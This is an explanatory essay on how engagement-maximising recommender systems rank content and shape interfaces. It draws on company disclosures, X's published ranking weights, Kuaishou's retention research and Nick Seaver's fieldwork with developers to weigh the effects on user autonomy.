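# Engagement-maximising recommender systems and user autonomy

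## What is an engagement-maximising recommender, and why is autonomy at issue?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for a particular user. Unlike a search engine, it does not require a query. Most large social media, video and music services run one, and many tune it to increase engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Critics say this weakens people's autonomy, their ability to govern their own choices by their own reasons and values. Defenders reply that the software learns what people like and gives them more of it.

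Suppose a woman opens a short-video app at 10:00 pm, meaning to watch for five minutes before bed. She types nothing, and a video starts to play. She swipes it away after two seconds, watches the next one to the end, twice plays a clip about restoring old chairs, and sends another to her sister. By 10:30 the feed is mostly chairs and other people's workshops, and she is enjoying it. At 10:50 she notices the time and puts the phone down.

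She has rated nothing and answered no questions, yet the company now knows a good deal about her. It relies on implicit feedback, which is behaviour from which engineers infer interest. The early swipe counts against a video, while the replay and the message to her sister count in favour. A thumbs-up or a survey answer would be explicit feedback, because she would be giving her opinion on purpose. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis written partly by staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, explains that behavioural data is attractive because there is more of it by many orders of magnitude, whereas a service can survey only a very small fraction of its users.

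The same authors define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation can be loose. Older people may read more slowly, so a system that treats time on an article as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Any claim that the woman found her fifty minutes worthwhile is likewise an inference from the time she spent.

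If she opens the app again tomorrow, she adds to its retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. She may also have taken part in an experiment without knowing it. In an A/B test, a company gives two random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change in the product. The gains can be tiny for any one person. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that the largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15%. Two billion people use Instagram each day, so even at one session each, the gain would come to three million extra sessions daily.

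### Why engagement pays

Most of these services cost the user nothing, and the company earns its money by selling advertisers a place between the videos. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which advertising supplied $59.4 billion. About 3.6 billion people used at least one of the company's apps on an average day in June, so each of them brought in roughly $16.50 of advertising over the quarter, or 18 cents a day. (That is a worldwide average, and it hides large differences between countries.)

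In the same results, the number of daily users rose by 3% over the year and the number of ads shown rose by 14%, so most of the increase in ads came from showing each person more of them. On the earnings call, Li attributed the increase to people spending more time on the service, a higher density of ads, and growth in users. She named delivering engaging experiences and making money from the resulting engagement as the two main drivers of revenue. Time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, which she attributed largely to better recommendations.

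Engagement also creates a feedback loop. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, points out that users who stay longer generate more data, which improves the recommender that kept them there.

Stray and colleagues note that even services funded by advertising often use one recommender to choose content and another to choose ads, with different objectives. The content recommender is designed to keep users watching, while the ad recommender separately estimates what they might buy. That separation may not last, since Meta is developing models that would power both kinds of recommendation.

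Subscriptions create a weaker version of the same incentive. A film service earns no more from a subscriber's tenth hour in a week than from her second, but it loses her fee if she cancels, and someone who has stopped watching has little reason to keep paying. So a subscription business has to care most about retention. Stray and colleagues add that current recommenders struggle to optimise for outcomes so far ahead, so they rely largely on shorter-term signals, such as whether she finishes an episode.

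This description best fits short video (TikTok, Reels, YouTube Shorts), where one item follows another without a break, and it fits the Facebook and Instagram feeds nearly as well. It also covers streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify, which optimise mainly for retention. These systems reach a very large number of people. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where people mostly write to each other and a feed matters less.

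Online shopping fits the engagement-maximising pattern less well. A shop succeeds when a customer finds the right kettle in one minute and pays for it, and online retailers have gone furthest in optimising directly for revenue or profit. *How have platforms addressed addictive design under the DSA*, a Tech Policy Press article on the European Union's Digital Services Act, does though count online marketplaces among the services that have more recently adopted the pattern. Public broadcasters fit it even less well. They want an audience, but they also have a remit to inform the public, which they can build into their recommenders. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, so that its recommender can use those ratings as well as clicks.

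### The ranking and the interface

The app's ranking system and its interface both influenced the woman that evening. The ranking system gave each candidate video a ranking score, a single number that reflects what she would probably do if she saw it, and put the highest-scoring videos at the top. The interface is everything around the videos, including autoplay, the endless feed, and the notification she would get the next day.

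Either of two changes to the app would probably have got her to bed earlier. It could have shown the same videos of chairs and workshops but stopped after each one and waited for a tap, which would have given her a moment to remember the five minutes she had planned. Or it could have kept the endless stream but filled it with random videos, which would have given her less reason to stay.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, made the most thorough inventory of interface designs that lengthen visits, make them more frequent or get users to disclose more. They opened accounts as teenagers living in the EU and examined all 17 platforms that the European Commission had then designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They found 63 kinds of design and 583 instances.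 Social media platforms used twice as many as the others. The researchers sorted the designs by strategy. Some entice people with pleasure or curiosity, some pressure them through social obligation, some lull them into carrying on without thinking, and some trap them by making it hard to leave.

The inventory shows that such designs are common on the largest services, at least for accounts that look like a teenager's. It does not measure how many minutes of use any of them adds. Chen and colleagues describe the lulling designs as autonomy-reducing, but that is part of how they define the category, and they did not test it.

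Ranking and interface also affect each other. When a single video fills the screen, the user must either stay or swipe, and both responses are easy to interpret. When she picks one of twenty thumbnails, her response to the other nineteen is much harder to interpret. This is one reason to look at the service as a whole, as Tech Policy Press recommends. The two parts are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged. For example, a ban on autoplay would not change how videos are ranked, and a feed sorted by date can still scroll endlessly.

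Long hours on social media do not by themselves show that personalised ranking is the cause. Stray and colleagues cite research in which people who gave it up for a while, or who could set limits on their future screen time, used social media less afterwards, a sign of habit and of trouble with self-control. But they add that earlier work found something similar for broadcast television, which shows everyone the same programmes.

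### What the two sides dispute

Defenders of the practice point out that the woman could have stopped after any video. Nobody deceived her about what the app was, and the system had little to go on except her own choices, so it showed her more chairs because she liked them. On this view, more time spent is mainly a sign of a better service. Meta takes that view when it treats time spent and reshares as strong indicators that the right content is reaching the right people. A company that ignored such evidence would have to substitute its own idea of what is good for her, which hardly seems more respectful of her choices. Critics focus on what the designers were trying to achieve. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, argues that exploitative design undermines autonomy by capturing attention, suppressing disengagement and steering behaviour at scale. AEPD's *Addictive Design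 and Digital Platforms*, an article from Spain's data protection authority, takes the milder view that a platform can be engaging without doing anything wrong, and that the trouble begins when engagement becomes the objective. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) raises the concern that, over months, these systems may shape what people prefer and subtly weaken their capacity for independent decisions.

The two sides could agree on nearly everything that happened between ten o'clock and ten to eleven. They disagree about whether her swipes are good evidence of what she wants, given that the company arranged the setting in which she made them. Facts about users can support either side. For example, Chen and colleagues cite a finding that about 40% of teenagers wish they spent less time on devices and social media. One side can point to the large number of teenagers whose behaviour and wishes don't match,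 and the other can reply that they are a minority.

Regulators and courts have already taken up the argument. In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, and in March a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reported for the European Parliament's research service. The science is less settled than one might infer from those decisions. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, aims to cover gaps and points of debate as well as the evidence.

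### Autonomy and wellbeing

As a working definition, autonomy is governing one's choices by one's own reasons and values. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, but even this rough definition helps with the case of the woman and her phone. Staying on it forty-five minutes longer than she planned is not by itself a loss of autonomy. If she thought of bed at a quarter past ten and decided that the chairs were worth a late night, she changed her mind. If she never thought of bed, or did but kept swiping against her own judgement, something other than her own reasons determined how she spent the evening.

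The definition covers more than what a user watches. Stray and colleagues distinguish control (a user's say over the recommender) from agency (her say over the rest of her life). A feed might give her full control over its topics and still keep her up later than she had decided to stay up.

Wellbeing is how well a user's life goes, including her health and how she feels about her life, and it can change independently of autonomy. She might deliberately spend the night watching trashy videos and feel terrible in the morning, or watch for an hour without ever having chosen to and feel cheerful afterwards. The studies that Stray and colleagues review have mixed results on wellbeing. In one, social media use was associated with higher life satisfaction among more than 2,000 college students. In another, people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks reported feeling better. Neither result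 shows whether the participants were using social media on their own terms.

Sometimes a service has to choose between a user's wellbeing and her autonomy. Stray and colleagues consider a case in which a user has made it plain that she wants to see dieting videos, but the service can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Hiding the videos might protect her health but would override her stated choice. They ask whether hiding them would be reasonable, or even obligatory, and leave the question open.

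## How does a feed decide what to show next?

When the woman with the short-video app swiped away her first clip, the app had a fraction of a second to pick another from many millions. Running a company's best prediction model on all of them at every swipe would take far too much computation. Large feeds therefore work in stages. A method that needs little computation discards nearly everything, and a more demanding one ranks what remains. The details are clearest for X, formerly Twitter, which has published much of the code behind its For You feed, including, since August 2026, the weights that turn predictions into a ranking.

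### From millions of items to one screen

A feed first gathers candidate posts. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation for the code that X released in January 2026, candidates come from the accounts a user follows and from everyone else. Finding recent posts by followed accounts takes little more than a lookup. For the rest, a model represents the user and each post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Stray and colleagues note that most recommenders work by finding patterns across users. The match therefore depends on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own, so a clip about restoring chairs can reach someone who has never searched for one.

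The feed also loads stored data about the user. By May 2026, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, this included the topics she follows, her IP address, the accounts that follow her back and a history of what the feed had already served her. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has seen and posts from accounts she has blocked, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog article based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives a few thousand candidates per request, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed.

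X's model then makes about sixty separate predictions about how this particular user would respond to each remaining candidate. These include how likely she is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. The model learned to make these predictions from records of what people did with earlier posts.

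The feed then has sixty numbers for each post and needs one, because it has to put the posts in order. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of behaviour × predicted value of behaviour)

The predicted value is a probability for yes-or-no actions, such as liking a post, and an expected number of seconds for time spent. The weight sets how much each unit of that value counts.

Suppose a feed scores each video by adding up a user's predicted responses, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 0.02 for each second watched. If the user has a predicted 10% chance of liking video A, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a watch time of 40 seconds, its score is (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 40) = 1.00.

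| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score if a comment weighs 10 | Score if a comment weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 30 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

When comments have a weight of 10, video B ranks first. If an engineer cuts that weight to 2, A ranks first, even though the users and the predictions stay the same. A and B tie at a weight of 5. C is the video people are most likely to like, but it ranks last at both 10 and 2. With comments at 10, C would rank first only if likes had a weight above about 5.3.

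So people have to choose the weights. Data can show that a viewer has a 6% chance of commenting on B, but not how much a comment should count, or whether an angry comment should count as much as a grateful one. Companies often compare weightings in A/B tests and keep the one that does best on a metric such as sessions or retention, but someone still has to choose the metric.

Sorting by score alone would make the feed rather monotonous, so most systems re-rank the posts. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If the user follows the account that posted video A but not the one that posted video B, that rule alone would cut B's score from 1.25 to 0.94 and put A back on top. A further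 step spreads out similar posts. Finally, the system inserts ads, and it may move ordinary posts so that each ad appears next to suitable ones.

Then the user responds, the app logs the response, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. Her responses also affect other people. According to comments in X's code cited by Antipov, a reaction mainly changes what people with similar behaviour see. The log covers only what the feed showed, so a post that nobody sees can't gather the likes that would raise its predictions. X partly corrects for this by occasionally moving a post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth place.

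### What YouTube, TikTok and X have rewarded

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), written by YouTube's engineers, is the best-known early account of such a system. It describes two neural networks. The first narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, and the second ranked those hundreds by roughly the watch time expected each time a video's thumbnail was shown. The engineers wrote that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish.

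"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" describes a simple method for predicting watch time. It trains a model to separate clicked thumbnails from ignored ones, weighting each click by the seconds watched afterwards and giving each ignored thumbnail a weight of one. The odds the model learns equal total watch time divided by the number of ignored thumbnails. Suppose a thumbnail appears 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of watching. The odds are 6,000 ÷ 980, or about 6.1, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds per appearance. A clickbait thumbnail that also appears 1,000 times and gets 60 clicks, each followed by 50 seconds of watching, would score only 3.2 despite having three times the clicks.

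By 2019 YouTube was predicting several viewer behaviours at once. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) sorted them into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. They combined the predictions by weighted multiplication instead of a sum, and tuned the weights by hand. People click on the top item partly because it is at the top, which distorts the logs. A small side network therefore learned the effect of position during training, to keep it out of the main model's estimates of interest.

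In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith of the New York Times described TikTok's formula from a leaked internal document, written for non-technical staff, which the company confirmed was authentic. In simplified form, the score was P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play), where V is the value that TikTok attaches to each behaviour. This is the same weighted sum as in the three-video example. According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was to gain daily users, and it optimised for retention and time spent to get there. Smith did not report the values of V, and TikTok may well use a different formula five years later.

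X's weights are public. The table gives the main ones in the August 2026 release, as Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* report them.

| Predicted behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message (each) | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
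| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code to correct them. The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so on an average post the chance of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

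The table shows that X's formula does not reward every kind of reaction. It lowers the score of posts that a user would probably want to get rid of. Time spent also counts for little, since a post needs 125 expected seconds to gain as much as it would from a like that was certain to happen. But nearly everything that raises a post's score is still a form of engagement. The formula has no term for whether the user learned something or was later glad to have read the post.

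The weights also change over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reported that in 2023 a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. In August 2026 a reply was worth five reposts, or twenty if the two users followed each other and the post was an original one. The comparison is loose because the weights multiply the outputs of different models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms tend to change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

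The latest release of X's code came in early December 2026. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each version with the help of the AI model Claude, found that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The penalty grew in absolute terms, as Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, but it fell from about 86 likes to 79 because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X states that a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, which would mean that its staff have chosen to give some replies no value, however accurately the model predicts them. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code.

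Publishing code does not make a feed fully open to inspection. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' doubts that an earlier version, released at the start of 2026, would help anyone trying to understand the service. The August release includes the real weights, which addresses part of that complaint. However, it provides synthetic data and scaled-down models for experiments, so outsiders can read what X rewards but cannot work out what a given person will see.

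### Optimising for the next visit

Every formula so far scores items by how a user will respond within seconds or minutes. Retention is harder to include because, if the woman opens the app again tomorrow, it is difficult to tell which of tonight's eighty videos brought her back.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published some of the most direct attempts at an answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a long run of decisions. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, treat each request for more videos as one decision in a series that has no fixed end. The software receives the user's profile, her recent behaviour and the context of the request. Its action is to choose the weights in the ranking score for that request. When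 she leaves, a clock starts, and it stops when she next opens the app. Training aims to minimise

g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃ + …

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the successive gaps between visits, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant gaps count for less.

Minimising the time between visits can conflict with maximising watch time per visit. One set of weights might hold a user for fifty minutes but keep her away for the next 24 hours, while another holds her for thirty minutes and brings her back in eight hours. A system that maximises time per visit would choose the first set, while Kuaishou's objective favours the second because she returns sooner.

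The team describe three difficulties. Whether a user returns depends on much besides the videos, such as her work and her friends. Very active users come back quickly whatever they see. The result of a decision also arrives hours or days later. Among other remedies, the team trained separate policies for more and less active users and counted immediate responses as extra rewards. They report gains in both retention and daily users, and Kuaishou put the system into full use. In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), also working with Kuaishou, later divided the credit for a return among the individual videos in the visit.

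In Kuaishou's 2023 system, engineers set the goal of getting users to return quickly, and the software searches for weights that achieve it, including how much a comment counts on a given evening. That goal is arguably closer to what users care about than clicks are, since people seldom keep returning to something useless. But the system earns the same reward whether a user came back quickly because yesterday's videos were worth her time or because she reaches for the phone whenever she is bored. A long-run objective may also create a separate problem, an incentive to alter users' tastes.

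### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, some companies have begun to replace the stages with generative recommenders. A generative recommender generates a list of existing videos to show, much as a language model generates a sentence.

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another system from Kuaishou. Every video gets a short series of code numbers, and similar videos get similar codes. A model takes the codes of the videos a user has watched and generates, one code at a time, a whole batch of videos to show her. A second model estimates how she would respond to several alternative batches, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce the better ones. Chatbot developers use the same technique, direct preference optimisation, to make preferred answers more likely. The system raised watch time on Kuaishou's main feed by 1.6%, which is a large gain for a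 mature product.

The change removes the separate steps of gathering and scoring candidates. Because the model composes a batch as a whole, it can learn how one video affects the next instead of relying on a multiplier to reduce repeats. People still decide what to favour, but they now do it by choosing what the second model should reward. Their decision is probably harder to inspect, because a trained network need not contain any one number for the worth of a reply, whereas anyone can see in X's table that a reply weighs ten times as much as a like.

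X has taken a smaller step in the same direction. Its older system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had built by hand, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The 2026 version uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that xAI adapted from its language model Grok-1. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, it works from a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions, without manual categories. But X still retrieves candidate posts, predicts how the user will behave and adds up those predictions with explicit weights, so it has changed how it makes predictions more than what it uses them for.

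### How the interface keeps the feed going

A ranking affects people only while they have the app open. Several common interface features make people less likely to close it or more likely to reopen it, each by removing a point at which they might otherwise have stopped.

Infinite scroll loads more items as the user nears the bottom of the page, so she no longer has to stop and click for another page. It also lets the feed arrive in small batches, and the app can use her response to one batch when it ranks the next.

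Autoplay starts another video when the current one finishes, which removes a stopping point. Chen and colleagues describe the end of a video as a natural moment to decide whether to go on. YouTube gave users a seven-second countdown when Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis examined its autoplay in *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (2023). With autoplay on, the top-ranked video plays unless the user acts to stop it.

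Pull-to-refresh lets users drag the screen down to reload the feed, which may or may not bring something good. Monge Roffarello and colleagues compare this to a slot machine, drawing on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory that rewards on an unpredictable schedule reinforce a habit most strongly. Users lose the sense of having caught up, since another pull might always bring something new. How unpredictable the reward is depends on the system behind the gesture. X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a second pull within that time may draw on the same pool as the first.

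Notifications cut short the longer break that begins when a user puts the phone down, by giving her a reason to pick it up at a time the company has chosen. Chen and colleagues stayed away from each platform for a week to observe its notifications. Some were not about anyone the user knew, such as Instagram's offer of a look at the day's most-watched reels. Such a message is a recommendation that arrives when the user has not opened the feed. Monge Roffarello and colleagues therefore distinguish "recapture notifications" from those that carry important information.

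Streaks count consecutive days of use. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going by sending each other pictures every day, and one missed day ends it. This discourages users from skipping a day and adds a social obligation, because the friend loses the count too. A streak can work without ranking, but each visit also exposes the user to the feed, which may keep them in the app longer.

These features appear in a catalogue of eleven "attention capture damaging patterns" that Monge Roffarello and colleagues drew up from earlier research. They searched a large computing database for papers published between January 2000 and June 2022, using terms such as "dark pattern", "smartphone addiction" and "attention economy". Of the 1,334 records returned, they removed 414 duplicates and ruled out 822 more based on titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 98 in full and kept 43. One author built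 a coding sheet from ten of these papers, and the others checked and adjusted it. The team used the sheet to settle on a definition, then reread all 43 papers to collect the patterns.

By their definition, such a pattern captures attention by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and it often leads people to forget what they came for, lose track of time, feel less in control and regret it afterwards. Besides the features above, the eleven include recommendations that play on guilty pleasures, ads that look like ordinary posts, repetitive tasks that unlock a reward, and accounts that are easy to open but hard to close. Four of the eleven are classed as deceptive because they create a false belief. The other seven, including infinite scroll and autoplay, tempt people without deceiving them.

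The catalogue has given researchers a common vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues used it as one starting point for their own inventory. It is weaker as evidence of harm because it draws only on papers that dealt with both manipulative interfaces and overuse, which could be expected to describe the designs as manipulative and connect them with overuse. The number of papers behind each design also varies, with 16 mentioning infinite scroll, 14 autoplay and only one "time fog", the practice of hiding how much time has passed. Like Chen and colleagues' inventory, the catalogue gives no estimate of how much time each design adds. Estimating that would require experiments that remove a feature.

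Monge Roffarello and colleagues call their list a typology, meaning a set of ideal types with no strict rule for deciding what belongs to each. They point out that autoplay is useful to someone who wants music while working. They also cite a study of YouTube in which participants mostly said that recommendations reduced their sense of control, but in 23% of cases said that recommendations supported it. Their answers depended on whether they had come to YouTube for something in particular or just to pass the time.

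## What do the people who build recommenders say they are trying to do?

People at each company chose the weights, the retention goals and the autoplay setting. When researchers ask developers what those choices are for, the developers usually say they want to help people find something they will enjoy among more music and video than anyone could get through. Some of the same developers also talk about getting users hooked. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studied the makers of music recommenders for about five years, gives the fullest account of how one person can say both.

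### Lunch with a chief scientist

Seaver did his fieldwork in the United States between 2011 and 2016, and took a long time to get inside a company. Firms gain little by letting an outsider watch, as he told the musicologist Allison Jerzak, so he started at research conferences, where he kept meeting the same people. Eventually one of them invited him in, and others who had ignored his emails began to answer. In *Slaps Roof of Algorithm*, an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet, he describes a three-month internship at a firm he calls Whisper. He also interviewed some developers repeatedly over several years to hear how their work was changing.

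In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) reports that Mike, chief scientist at the personalised radio company Willow, described his job as making sure that the music was awesome. (Both names are pseudonyms.) A Willow listener types in the name of an artist, and the service plays an endless stream of similar songs, adjusting as she skips some and rates others highly. Mike had joined as an intern and became the company's first engineer. Fifteen years later he managed what he called "teams of teams".

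Mike was proud of how closely Willow's music recommender could adapt to people. Some listeners want songs very like the one they asked for, while others prefer to wander. Some skip constantly and others hardly touch the controls, so the system adjusts how much a skip counts. Mike explained that Willow can't adapt this way to new listeners because it has no information about them, so it just plays hits in their first week to keep them coming back. "Get them addicted," he said. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked."

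Playing hits to a new listener is a reasonable way to please her, because those are the songs she is most likely to enjoy. If she stays, Willow will learn enough to offer her something better. In the first week, at least, a developer who wanted only to hook her might choose much the same songs as one who wanted only to please her. Seaver detected no irony when Mike said that he was working in his listeners' interest and also trying to get them addicted.

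Seaver's explanation is that people in the industry had come to treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. Developers want listeners to be satisfied, and satisfied listeners tend to come back. The company can count who comes back but cannot see who is satisfied, so developers work on the number of returning listeners. After a while, they treat satisfying people and keeping them as the same task. Someone who believes this can promise both without lying. Seaver adds that it eased a tension within firms. Developers often told him that they wanted to help users, while the business side wanted to capture them, and retention served both aims.

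As with Kuaishou's retention goal, though, people can come back without being satisfied. Seaver told Jerzak about a family dinner at a steakhouse where the music was a bizarre mix, mostly crooners. His sister guessed that somebody had started a Frank Sinatra station on Pandora, a radio service much like Willow, and never touched it again. They found the player at the bar, and she was right. Nobody had ever pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, so the software had no feedback on which songs fit the station. Judged by listening hours alone, the steakhouse could still have looked like a devoted listener.

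### From predicting ratings to keeping users

Developers did not always think this way. The first modern recommenders appeared in the mid-1990s as tools for people facing too many messages, films or songs. They asked users to rate things, predicted how the same users would rate other things, and succeeded to the extent that the predictions were right. The standard measure of success was root mean square error, or RMSE:

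RMSE = √( average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

Suppose a system predicts that someone will give three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and she gives them 5, 3 and 2. The errors are 1, 0 and 3, and their squares are 1, 0 and 9. The average of the squares is 3.33, and its square root is about 1.83 stars. This is higher than the plain average error of 1.33 because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

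Netflix made this measure famous. In 2006, when its business was still mailing DVDs to people's homes, it offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the RMSE of its predictions by 10%. The team that won in 2009 had reduced the error from about 0.95 stars to 0.86 on a scale of one to five stars. Netflix never used the winning system. Its engineers used to tell conference audiences that the system was unwieldy and needed too much computing, but Seaver thinks the change in the company's business was a more important reason.

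Accuracy also had problems as a goal. People often give the same item different ratings on different days. If a woman gives a film four stars on Friday and three on Monday, the best available prediction is 3.5, which is off by half a star both times. Researchers called the limit this sets on accuracy the "magic barrier". A worse problem was that, in studies that asked users how satisfied they were, a lower RMSE no longer went with higher satisfaction past a certain point. This makes sense, since a user doesn't benefit from a more accurate estimate of how much she would dislike a film she was never going to watch.

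By 2012 the field's main conference had a workshop on how to evaluate recommenders "beyond RMSE". Two years later Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering put up a slide with an enormous, crossed-out "RMSE".

Some academics argued for asking users more and better questions, but most of the industry turned to logs of behaviour, because streaming had given it a great deal of new data. A streaming service can record the minute at which a viewer stopped watching, while a company that posts DVDs can't tell whether anyone watched to the end. Companies had also started to change and test their software every week or even every day, and they needed data that arrived just as fast. Developers also considered the logs more truthful than ratings, a belief that Seaver traces to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do and distrusts what they report about themselves.

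Netflix's engineers explained the new approach in a 2012 blog post. They wrote that they were now concerned with their members' enjoyment, which they measured by how much time people spent watching and how long they kept paying. Seaver calls such measures captivation metrics. They include the number of people who use a service each day or month, and "dwell time", the length of a visit. Startups displayed them on screens around the office, partly because investors cared so much about them. Mike told Seaver that Willow had measured the effect of every change on listening and retention.

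Under the old system, a user could show that the software's two-star prediction was wrong by giving four stars. The new metrics track retention, so she can register an objection only by leaving.

Seaver's history describes a broad drift, with exceptions. Researchers were already studying implicit feedback in 1994, and explicit opinions never quite disappeared. YouTube's 2019 ranking system, for instance, predicted likes and dismissals as well as watch time. Seaver has good evidence of what people in the field told each other about success, but weaker evidence of how much weight any particular company gave each measure.

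### The teaching of habit

The word "hooked" had a nearby source in Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which the behavioural scientist B. J. Fogg founded in 1998 to study how computing products can change what people believe and do. He named the field "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". According to Seaver, the lab's alumni include a co-founder of Instagram and Nir Eyal, whose *Hooked* (2014) is a handbook on building habit-forming products. Another alumnus, Tristan Harris, is a former Google product manager who became one of the best-known critics of such products.

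Eyal's method is a loop with four steps. A trigger, such as a notification or a moment of boredom, prompts a simple action, such as opening an app. The action brings a reward that varies each time. The user then contributes something to the app, perhaps by following an account, which makes the next visit more rewarding and supplies the next trigger. After enough rounds, the user's feelings are enough to trigger the action. Eyal's example is someone who feels a pang of loneliness and is scrolling through Facebook before she thinks rationally about it.

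Fogg and Eyal both answer the charge of manipulation by saying that the user acts voluntarily. Fogg defines persuasion as a noncoercive attempt to change attitudes or behaviour, which excludes force and trickery. Seaver calls this an "ethical shield" and thinks that most such techniques fall somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Eyal's example fits the defence rather badly, because it is odd to defend a product by saying that people chose to use it if it succeeds when they open it without thinking.

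It is hard to say how much this teaching changed actual products. Seaver thinks a loose version of these ideas had become common sense in the software industry, sustained by popular books, summits and workshops, and that Mike was not quoting Eyal. At one such annual event, the behavioural economist Dan Ariely taught founders how to retain staff and turn visitors into customers. Seaver's account seems plausible, but a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared method. A company that had never heard of Fogg could arrive at much the same feed by running A/B tests on retention.

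### How developers picture the listener

Seaver's book *Computing Taste* (2022) draws on the same fieldwork and is kinder to the developers than the word "trap" might suggest. Pleasants (2024), in *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, reads it as a portrait of earnest people who love music and believe in their work. The developers say they are motivated by care for the music and its listeners. They also know what their critics say. Seaver told Jerzak that developers sometimes sent him articles by academic critics of big data that he had assumed only people like himself read. He added that thinking about one's own position does not guarantee making the right decision.

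He found that the developers wanted to be ready for whatever taste turned out to be. He had expected them to hold theories of taste, so that someone who thought people like music for its sound would build software to analyse sound, and someone who thought people like what their friends like would look for data on friends. They did have firm ideas about listeners, whom they divided into two kinds. A "lean-forward" listener searches, clicks and puts up with a few bad songs to discover something new. A "lean-back" listener wants something pleasant in the background without being bothered.

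The developers saw themselves as lean-forward listeners and most of their users as lean-back listeners. This matters for autonomy because lean-back listeners rarely give the system feedback, so it has to choose for them with very little information. Some developers worried that they were sorting people into fixed types, and they began to speak of lean-back situations instead. The same person might explore in the evening but want to make no decisions at the gym. This view is more respectful of users, but it gives the company a reason to find out what situation each user is in.

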